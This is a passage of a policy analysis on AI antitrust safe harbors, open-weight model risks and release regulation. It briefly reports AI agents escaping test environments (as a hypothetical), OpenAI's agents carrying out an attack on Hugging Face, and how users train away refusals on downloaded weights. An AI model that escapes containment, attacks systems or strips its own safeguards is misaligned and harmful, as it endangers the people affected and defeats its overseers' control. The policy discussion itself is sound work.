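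A common safety test is also fairly easy to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint tests can find dangers that a developer would miss on its own, and that shared computing could help smaller laboratories take part. The legal risk is greater if the test requires equipment that only the leading companies own, or if cloud providers refuse to serve developers that haven't passed it.

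The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture and, if the venture notifies the government, limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount. But anyone can still sue, and the Act generally doesn't cover promises to restrict research outside the venture. It could protect rival developers while they build a test together, but probably not if they agreed to stop training any model that failed.

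Delaying training together is the riskiest of the three, because each company gives up its own decision about how fast to advance. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for such an agreement. The companies' best argument would be that the delay was necessary for a legitimate joint project. Suppose two developers discover that their agents can use the same flaw to escape from test environments. If they stop only the affected training runs for ten days while a joint team repairs the flaw, the delay is closely tied to the repair. An agreement to train nothing new for 90 days would not be closely tied to it, and a court might condemn that agreement without hearing much about safety.

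A delay required by law, such as the wait in Amodei's November outline, avoids the competition-law problem because the companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement. Amodei wrote that month that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan. Legal 500 points out that with the White House accord, by contrast, Trump brought the companies together to regulate themselves but gave them no immunity.

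### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

An antitrust safe harbor lets competitors cooperate on specified matters without breaching competition law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California), would create one for AI security. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill's text is much broader.

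The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance about AI security risks, including theft by certain foreign states, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight and dangerous self-improvement. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce these risks. For a delay, they would first have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

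The companies would still face some legal risk. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes to play only an "insubstantial" part. If a delay also saved each company $5 billion, plaintiffs would argue that the saving was a substantial reason for it. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall. The exemption also wouldn't apply to Article 101, so a delay that was legal in the US could still break EU law if it affected European customers.

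In other respects the bill protects the companies too much. They would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for approval, so they could stop training the day after sending a notice. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and the exemption never expires. The department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so it apparently couldn't pass them to officials responsible for AI safety.

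The clause against price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts refers only to the exchange of information and assistance, but PolicyRisk's *S5105* summarises it as if it covered the whole bill. The "exclusive purpose" test should stop companies from adding a price agreement to a delay, but Congress could easily remove any doubt by extending the clause to delays as well.

A Just Security article by people who advised the bill's sponsors says the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". It relies heavily on the companies' burden of proof. That is a good safeguard once a case reaches court, but customers are unlikely to sue over an agreement they have never heard of.

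The Senate bill, S. 5105, and its House companion, H.R. 9914, went to their chambers' Judiciary Committees. By 30 August, Banks was the Senate bill's only cosponsor, and the Senate had held no roll-call vote on it. Congress had passed no new AI law by early December, according to Ya Libnan. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

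Critics see the request for an exemption as an attempt to form a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the leading companies spend enormous sums on training because they fear being overtaken, and that an agreement would let them spend less without that fear. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

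Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026). An agreement that bound only the leading companies could do this. If they stopped for 90 days while a challenger 180 days behind kept working at its usual pace, the challenger would halve their lead. A cartel would try to prevent that, for example by getting the government to impose the same delay on the challenger or by refusing to rent it computing power.

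Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it an interest in slowing rivals. Legislators can set conditions that would make a cartel much less profitable, and, as with safety rules, they don't have to judge the companies' motives to do so.

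| Condition | What it would prevent | The Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Delays with no real safety purpose | Prior notice and possible injunctions, but no approval |
| Published terms | Hidden restrictions | Notices stay secret |
| No discussion of prices or customers | Use of safety meetings to divide the market | Explicit only for sharing information and assistance |
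| Entry open to newcomers | Exclusion of rivals | No requirement |
| Expiry date | A permanent slowdown | None |

Supervision alone is not enough. In the 1930s the National Recovery Administration, a federal agency, approved industry codes that often kept prices high. The American Conservative cites the agency as a precedent for an AI cartel. A supervisor should therefore have a safety expert and a competition lawyer examine each proposed delay, and approve it only if the companies can name the danger and explain how the extra time would reduce it. An official should also attend the companies' meetings and keep a record.

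Publishing the terms of a safety agreement would let customers and smaller developers challenge a restriction. The companies could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they should have to disclose who is taking part, what they have agreed to delay and for how long. They should not exchange plans for prices, customers or future products. The American Conservative describes how railway cartels used published rates to catch members who cut their prices. Embedded evaluators could similarly help a cartel if they passed one company's business plans to another, so they should report only whether each company has kept the agreement.

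Newcomers should be able to join on the same terms or stay out without losing access to chips, cloud computing or investors. Huijts makes a similar point about European law, which he thinks may allow companies to discuss common safety standards if those discussions don't stop competitors from entering or expanding. Congress could also make the safe harbor conditional on open-weight releases. But if outsiders are building equally dangerous models, leaving them free to continue would defeat the purpose of the delay. The government would then need to set a rule for everyone above a capability threshold, because the leading companies should not decide which competitors must stop.

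An approved delay might last 60 days and be extended only if the companies presented new evidence of the danger. The safe harbor could expire after three years, so Congress would have to check whether the agreements had reduced risk before renewing it.

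## What open release changes about the risk

An agreement among the leading companies, or a law that restricts their closed models, does nothing about an equally capable model that anyone can download. This is the main reason for wanting limits on open release, and the argument for such limits has four premises:

- Users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.
- The developer can't recall a release.
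- Some models would add materially to what attackers can already do.
- Users could get most of the benefits from a less open release.

The argument needs all four. For example, if a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it hardly matters that nobody can recall it.

### Removing the safeguards

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can often train away its refusals easily. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded requests.

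GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave substantial help even with its safeguards in place. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved developing attack code without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it was compared with. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the biology result is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

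The best objection is that a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. For some models, they first filtered the training data to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. They did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

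This is good evidence that a safeguard can survive release, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned much of what it needs to attack it.

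Another possible method is "modular training strategies". In July 2026, Amodei called research on them by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising for open-weight safety. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that nothing can make an open-weight frontier model safe. He is probably right about cyber capabilities for now, but the filtering results are more encouraging for biology.

### Releases that nobody can recall

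Nobody seriously disputes that downloaded copies of a model are permanent, but people disagree about how long they stay dangerous. Permanence matters more for biological threats than for cyberattacks, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can protect a population from a pathogen.

Defenders of open release point out that closed weights can also leak. But a thief has reasons to keep stolen weights private, while open release makes them available to everyone at once.

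Permanence is an advantage for honest users. If a hospital builds its software on an open-weight model, the supplier can't change or withdraw the model. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June, when the government's directive led the company to disable Fable 5 overnight.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what other available tools allow. Estimating it requires an assumption about what attackers would use if the developer didn't publish the model. Suppose criminals with a new open-weight model would carry out 20 serious attacks a year. The table shows how many of those attacks the release adds under four such assumptions.

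| What attackers would use instead | Attacks in the first year without the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 8 | 12 |
| Older open-weight models | 15 | 5 |
| Closed models whose filters they sometimes get past | 17 | 3 |
| Older open-weight models for four months, then a foreign model as good as the new one | 18.3 | 1.7 |

A developer deciding whether to release a single model can reasonably compare it with what attackers already have. But if every developer does this, the total number of attacks can grow without any one release appearing dangerous. Four releases that each add three attacks would raise the total from 8 to 20. A government that can influence all the releases should therefore also consider their combined effect. The FRONTIER Act leans toward this approach, because it doesn't excuse a model's help to attackers on the grounds that another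 model offers the same help.

The last row of the table is the best argument against one country restricting open-weight models on its own. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that these models pose special dangers but argues that an American ban would increase those dangers. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and a ban would leave China to supply the rest of the world, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

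The calculation should also subtract attacks that defenders use the model to prevent. If defenders prevented four a year, the release would still add eight attacks a year compared with search engines, but it would reduce the total by one compared with closed models. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree about whether to publish it, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

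OpenAI used two of these baselines before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as it could in biology and cyberattacks, as a well-equipped attacker might. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

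The study is a good example for other developers because it tested what people could turn the weights into, not just how the released version behaved. But its results are no longer reassuring, because an open-weight model now scores higher than o3 on an index of overall capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, compared with 147.3 for o3.

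Public tests of newer models have been less thorough in this respect. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals, and it notes that Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards. In biology, the laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. AISI has since found that the best models beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, but nobody appears to have shown publicly how much a 2026 open-weight model would help an attacker make a weapon.

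### How far open models are behind

Marginal risk also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because a longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, Epoch AI, May | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
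| Overall capability, CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Separate cyber tasks, AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks, AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For the separate tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, which ranged from those a technically trained beginner could solve to those that take an expert. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best closed model for cyberattacks even when it came out. Epoch's October figure suggests that the lag has stopped shrinking, although the two organisations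 use different tests.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adjust its set-up to suit them. But Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that couldn't have been in its training data. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, overlaps with the interval for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model.

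An average lag can also hide important differences between models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, K3, completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had first done so in April, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months later. But K3 completed only 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

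A patient attacker could still keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that one such attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If K3 costs about the same, 22 attempts would cost roughly $1,000.

Open-weight developers have also caught up using much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's compute threshold and less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The two models' scores differ by less than two points.

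### What the head start is worth

Restricting a closed model gives defenders an advantage only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Suppose security companies get a new closed model on its first day and the public gets it with strict filters. By day 28, the companies have found a serious flaw in a piece of software and its maker has released a fix. Some operators install fixes quickly, so the share of their systems still exposed halves every 30 days. Others, such as hospitals with old equipment, take 120 days to halve it. The table shows what share is still exposed when the open-weight equivalent arrives.

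| | Equivalent after 4 months | Equivalent after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick operators | 11% | 1% |
| Slow operators | 58% | 34% |
| Slow operators whose supplier gets access 8 weeks late | 80% | 47% |

The restriction greatly helps quick operators, since without it attackers could have used the model while every system was exposed. But slow operators would still be at serious risk after four months. The last row resembles Project Glasswing, which added many organisations in power, water and health care eight weeks after it began. Giving these organisations earlier access and help with installing repairs could protect them more than stricter filters on the closed model would.

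Attackers can also learn from security fixes. In October, researchers at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Software makers therefore need to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Once an open-weight model matches an older closed model, the closed model's filter stops few determined attackers but still blocks defenders. The company should then relax that filter and keep its strictest limits for capabilities that no open-weight model has.

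Four or seven months would help far less against a biological attack because, according to Amodei, a defence against a new pathogen takes years to develop even in the best case. So limits on AI help with dangerous biology can't work for long unless they also cover open-weight models.

### What users would lose with a less open release

The case for restriction assumes that users could get most of the benefits without public weights. Those benefits include lower prices, independent research, privacy and defence against attacks.

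Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use than closed ones, which helps attackers as well as other users. AISI estimates that an attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, which can't happen when a single developer sells access to its model.

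Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work, such as looking for hidden aims. Mowshowitz points out that a developer can give researchers the weights without publishing them. This would preserve much of the benefit, although the weights could leak, and the company could refuse a researcher whose findings it expected to dislike. A law could reduce the risk of such refusals by letting an independent body choose the researchers.

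Privacy is harder to preserve without open weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open-weight models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. A developer could install a closed model on sealed machines in a customer's building, but the customer would still need the developer's permission to use it.

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best example of how open release helps defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The team first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would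 usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log outside the company.

OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face had started its investigation with open-source models before the two companies made contact. Hugging Face has an interest in the story because it runs a platform for open models. But it said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

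The episode shows that an open-weight model can be useful when a closed one fails, but it doesn't show that developers should publish every model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier but still good enough to analyse the log. Approved access to a closed model might also have solved the problem with the filters, if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand, but the passwords would still have left the company.

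Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and computing power, while a small hospital may be unable to run GLM-5.2 at all.

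### The industry letter and the replies

In July 2026 the dispute became a contest between companies. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published a letter against restricting open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

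Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It accepts that they carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can control or easily trace modified copies. But it says defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models create single points of failure. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

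The letter's comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and send everyone the correction. Nobody can read a model's 753 billion parameters that way, and a criminal has no reason to install a safer version. Outside researchers can learn a lot from testing open weights, but their findings don't make the copies already in use safer.

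Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position. The same article reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had charged that closer scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture.

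Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

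Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and he wanted tests to settle the question before release. Testing is better than assuming either answer, but his proposal could be stricter than it sounds. If an open-weight model proves dangerous and its developer has no safeguard that survives release, a rule against releasing dangerous models would prohibit publishing its weights. Amodei also conceded that the tests would work only if they were global and China cooperated.

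Mowshowitz accuses the letter's signatories of promoting openness only for other companies' products. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, so cheap models increase demand for what they sell. Because of these interests, the long list of companies that signed is weak evidence that open release is safe, though the letter's arguments could still be right.

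### Whether open weights disperse power

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves, even though the letter promises to take AI out of "the hands of a few providers". In the compressed format that CAISI used, each parameter takes up one byte, so GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes. The Nvidia H200, one of the chips in the test, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill more than five H200s.

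An organisation would probably use a server with eight such chips. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. A university, a medium-sized company or a criminal gang could afford this for at least a few days. Most households and small clinics could not afford it for long and would have to use a cloud company's service. Some of the largest cloud companies are also leading AI developers or their partners.

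Open weights still give these users a choice they wouldn't otherwise have. If one host raises its price or refuses a lawful customer, another can offer the same model. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware also improve quickly, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that they matched frontier performance within a year or less. Ordinary users and people who intend misuse can therefore both run models at home that perform as well as the best models did about a year earlier.

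Open weights mainly weaken two of the leading companies' three kinds of power: market power and control over access. They do much less to limit the third, private use of a stronger model, because a company with a lead of four to seven months can use its model for its own research or business before anyone else catches up. Users of open weights also depend on a few developers to train the next model, and those developers can stop publishing at any time.

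Wide access could eventually lead to more central control. Mowshowitz argues that if dangerous open-weight models spread, governments might respond with much heavier surveillance of everyone who could use them, and that withholding such models would have left people freer. This is speculative, but officials already reacted hastily to Fable 5 when they could still withdraw it. After an attack using a model they couldn't withdraw, they might try to control the chips and the people who use them.

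## Rules for releasing open-weight models

A government can regulate open-weight model releases in at least five ways, which differ in what triggers the rules, who decides, and what happens to a model that fails.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for open and closed models | The ordinary coverage threshold | A regulator or licensed evaluator | The developer must fix, suspend or withdraw it |
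| Exemption below a capability level | A test result or compute total above that level | A legislature or agency sets the level | It loses the exemption and faces the full duties |
| Graded release | The result of a risk assessment | The developer, or an agency that sets the grades | Fewer people get access, on stricter terms |
| Delayed release | Completion of the model or its sale as a closed service | A legislature sets the period, and an agency may extend it | It stays closed until it passes a later test |
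| Duties on hosts | A company offers the weights for download or runs the model for customers | The host, under an agency's supervision | The host removes it, but other copies remain |

The argument for giving developers of open and closed models the same duties is that an attacker can do the same harm with either kind of model. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any good reason for the government to check the safeguards on closed models applies to open ones too. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Opponents usually object that this makes checking the safeguards pointless, but the model should still be tested with them removed.

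### What the laws say about open models

The EU AI Act combines the first two designs. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption.

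The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including incident reporting. But once the weights are public, the developer can't see how people use them, so it will learn of many incidents only if somebody tells it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges this problem. For open models, the Code therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

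California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no separate category for open models. A large developer must have a safety framework and issue a report with each new model, whether or not it publishes the weights. Neither law expressly requires the developer to test what a model could do after other people modify its weights, which is the most important question about an open release.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, also has no separate rules for open weights, judging by the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but its general rules affect them. It defines deployment to include supplying a model for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts. Supplying a model mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer could let outside testers examine the weights before it had to publish a report. Publishing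 the weights of a model already sold as a closed service can also require a new report. Trahan's revised bill might treat open weights differently.

### When a neutral duty becomes a ban

A law can prohibit open release without mentioning it. For example, if every frontier developer had to prevent unauthorised people from copying its weights for as long as the model existed, no developer could comply after publishing them. SB 53 avoids this by limiting its security duty to "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act does so by limiting its own to "nonpublic" weights.

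The federal bill defines a critical safety incident less carefully. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. It presumably means that a model escapes human control, but a developer also gives up control of a model by publishing it, so a literal reading could make every open release a reportable incident. SB 53 avoids most of the problem because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

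The bill also treats any "unauthorized" modification of the weights as an incident. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify it for any purpose, so no modification would be unauthorised. But a developer with a more responsible licence, which forbids users to remove safeguards, might have to report everyone who removes them. Congress could fix both definitions by excluding published weights and requiring reports of serious harm instead.

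A duty to withdraw an unsafe model causes a similar problem. The developer of an open model can delete the file from its website, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. If a company with $70 billion in revenue sees a 5% chance that the European Commission will demand a recall and impose the maximum fine of $2.1 billion, its expected loss is $105 million, which could easily exceed what it earns from giving a model away. The Commission probably wouldn't punish a company for failing to do the impossible, but the company's lawyers can't be sure of that.

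Later versions of California's failed SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. A law with this limit would permit open release, but the government could not stop a dangerous model after publication, so preventing harm would depend mostly on the decision whether to publish. If legislators want to prohibit the publication of some models, they should say which ones and who may challenge the prohibition, so that developers don't have to infer a ban from a security clause.

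The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act also may not cover companies that only host models. It applies to what a frontier developer does with its model, and a hosting company has usually not trained a frontier model. The Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop distributing the weights while a hosting company continued to offer them. States might be able to fill this gap, because the bill preserves their power to regulate companies that deploy models.

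### Two plans for graded release

Özcan and colleagues want access to depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI would first define threat scenarios, risk thresholds and test methods. Specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure would help, either through a standing scientific board like the one that advises the international chemical weapons inspectors or by working with national security agencies on secret information. The developer would then apply the standards to its model and choose a form of release:

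- Anyone can download a model that stays below the thresholds.
- Only credentialed researchers can download a model that exceeds them but has clear scientific value.
- Researchers can experiment with a riskier model in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights out of their hands.
- The developer may have to withhold the most dangerous models from the public altogether.

The plan's main strength is that every developer would use the same thresholds. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its Claude Opus 4 model as a potential weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek published weights for a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company may publish a model that another would restrict. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

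Restricted downloads are the weakest part. They are modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data. But a single leak can make a model's weights permanently available to everyone. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were circulating online within about a week. If 500 researchers each have a 0.2% chance of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. A sandbox is much safer for any model that would be dangerous if released publicly, although it rules out some research that requires the weights.

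In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published a more detailed plan. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets out six stages for developers.

1. The developer identifies how the model could cause harm, through misuse or by accident. For example, a harmless-looking round of further training can weaken a model's safeguards.
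2. It sets risk thresholds by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The thresholds are lower than for a closed model, because the developer can't exclude anyone.
3. It tests the worst case by altering the model as an attacker would, and compares the result with existing models and tools.
4. It puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green allows full publication, yellow requires restricted or staged release, and red means that the developer suspends the release.
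5. It reduces the risk, mostly before publication. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longest, while users can disable an added filter easily.
6. It assigns responsibility inside the company and works with hosting platforms, which can check users and keep track of altered versions.

The third-stage test matters because, although most people lack the skill to retrain a large model, one professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else. Tse and colleagues also call for new tests after any material change, such as adding tools or switching from a closed service to open weights.

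Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to more people through its own service, and finally as published weights. This gave defenders some time, but publishing the weights was as irreversible as it would have been on day one. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn browser fixes into working attacks, which suggests that the released model still had a dangerous ability. Staging reduces risk only if defenders use the time to repair systems, or if the developer is willing to stop when the tests go badly.

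The framework also leaves the developer to judge its own model. Its second stage calls for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two companies could in good faith put the same model in different zones. A company eager for users could also choose the more convenient zone. A government could adopt the six stages but have an outside evaluator repeat the worst-case test and approve the zone.

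Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right for today's models, but nobody can monitor or shut down every copy of an open model. A government using the framework should therefore add a test for loss of control.

### One model under five designs

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Kestrel with 2×10^26 FLOP. With its safeguards removed, Kestrel takes over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts, while the best existing open-weight model succeeds in one of ten. In biology it helps an attacker no more than a search engine would.

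Under equal duties, the result depends on which version the evaluators test. Kestrel might pass as a closed service with filters and vetted customers but fail as a download, because those controls would disappear. If the evaluators tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, they might approve both releases. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on Kestrel but not permission to publish its weights. The government could intervene only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

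If the law exempted models below a capability level based on their average score across dangers, it could exempt Kestrel entirely. A Kestrel score of 9 out of 10 for cyber danger and 1 for biological danger would average 5, below a limit of 6. The law should set a separate limit for each danger and remove the exemption if a model exceeds any of them. Kestrel's developer would then need strong cyber safeguards but could skip the expensive biological ones.

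Graded release suits Kestrel better. The plan in *Beyond the Binary* would let security researchers study it in a sandbox. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai would probably put it in the yellow zone, or in the red zone if its attacks crossed the framework's limit for cyber offence. The developer couldn't easily move it to the green zone by filtering its training data, because filtering works less well for cyber skills than for biology.

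Under delayed release, the developer might hold Kestrel back for 120 days while operators install software repairs. If the repairs were ready when the delay began and operators installed them at the speeds assumed earlier, quick operators would still have 6% of their systems exposed at the end of the delay, and slow operators would have 50%. The same delay would achieve little for a model with Kestrel's strengths reversed.

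Duties on hosts would begin only after the developer published Kestrel. A company running the model for customers could check their identities and watch for patterns of attack. This would catch some careless criminals, but it could not stop a gang running Kestrel on its own servers. Hosting duties are therefore useful for an open model that is already released, but they are a poor reason to approve releasing one that would otherwise be too dangerous.

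### A safe harbor in exchange for open models

All five designs restrict release, but a government may also want more American open-weight models. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed a trade. The leading companies want an antitrust safe harbor to cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. A company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

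The schedule is meant to let businesses plan products around the next American open model, which they can't do now because American companies publish these models irregularly. Chinese developers publish more often and usually under more permissive licences. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and American ones 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute.

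Congress would have to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If failure excused the company from publishing anything, a company that wanted to keep its models closed would have a reason to submit one that was bound to fail. But a company that would lose its safe harbor if its model failed would pressure the evaluators to pass it. A better rule would give the company, say, six months to submit a safer substitute, such as a smaller model trained on filtered data, and remove the safe harbor only if it missed that deadline. The government would choose and pay the evaluator.

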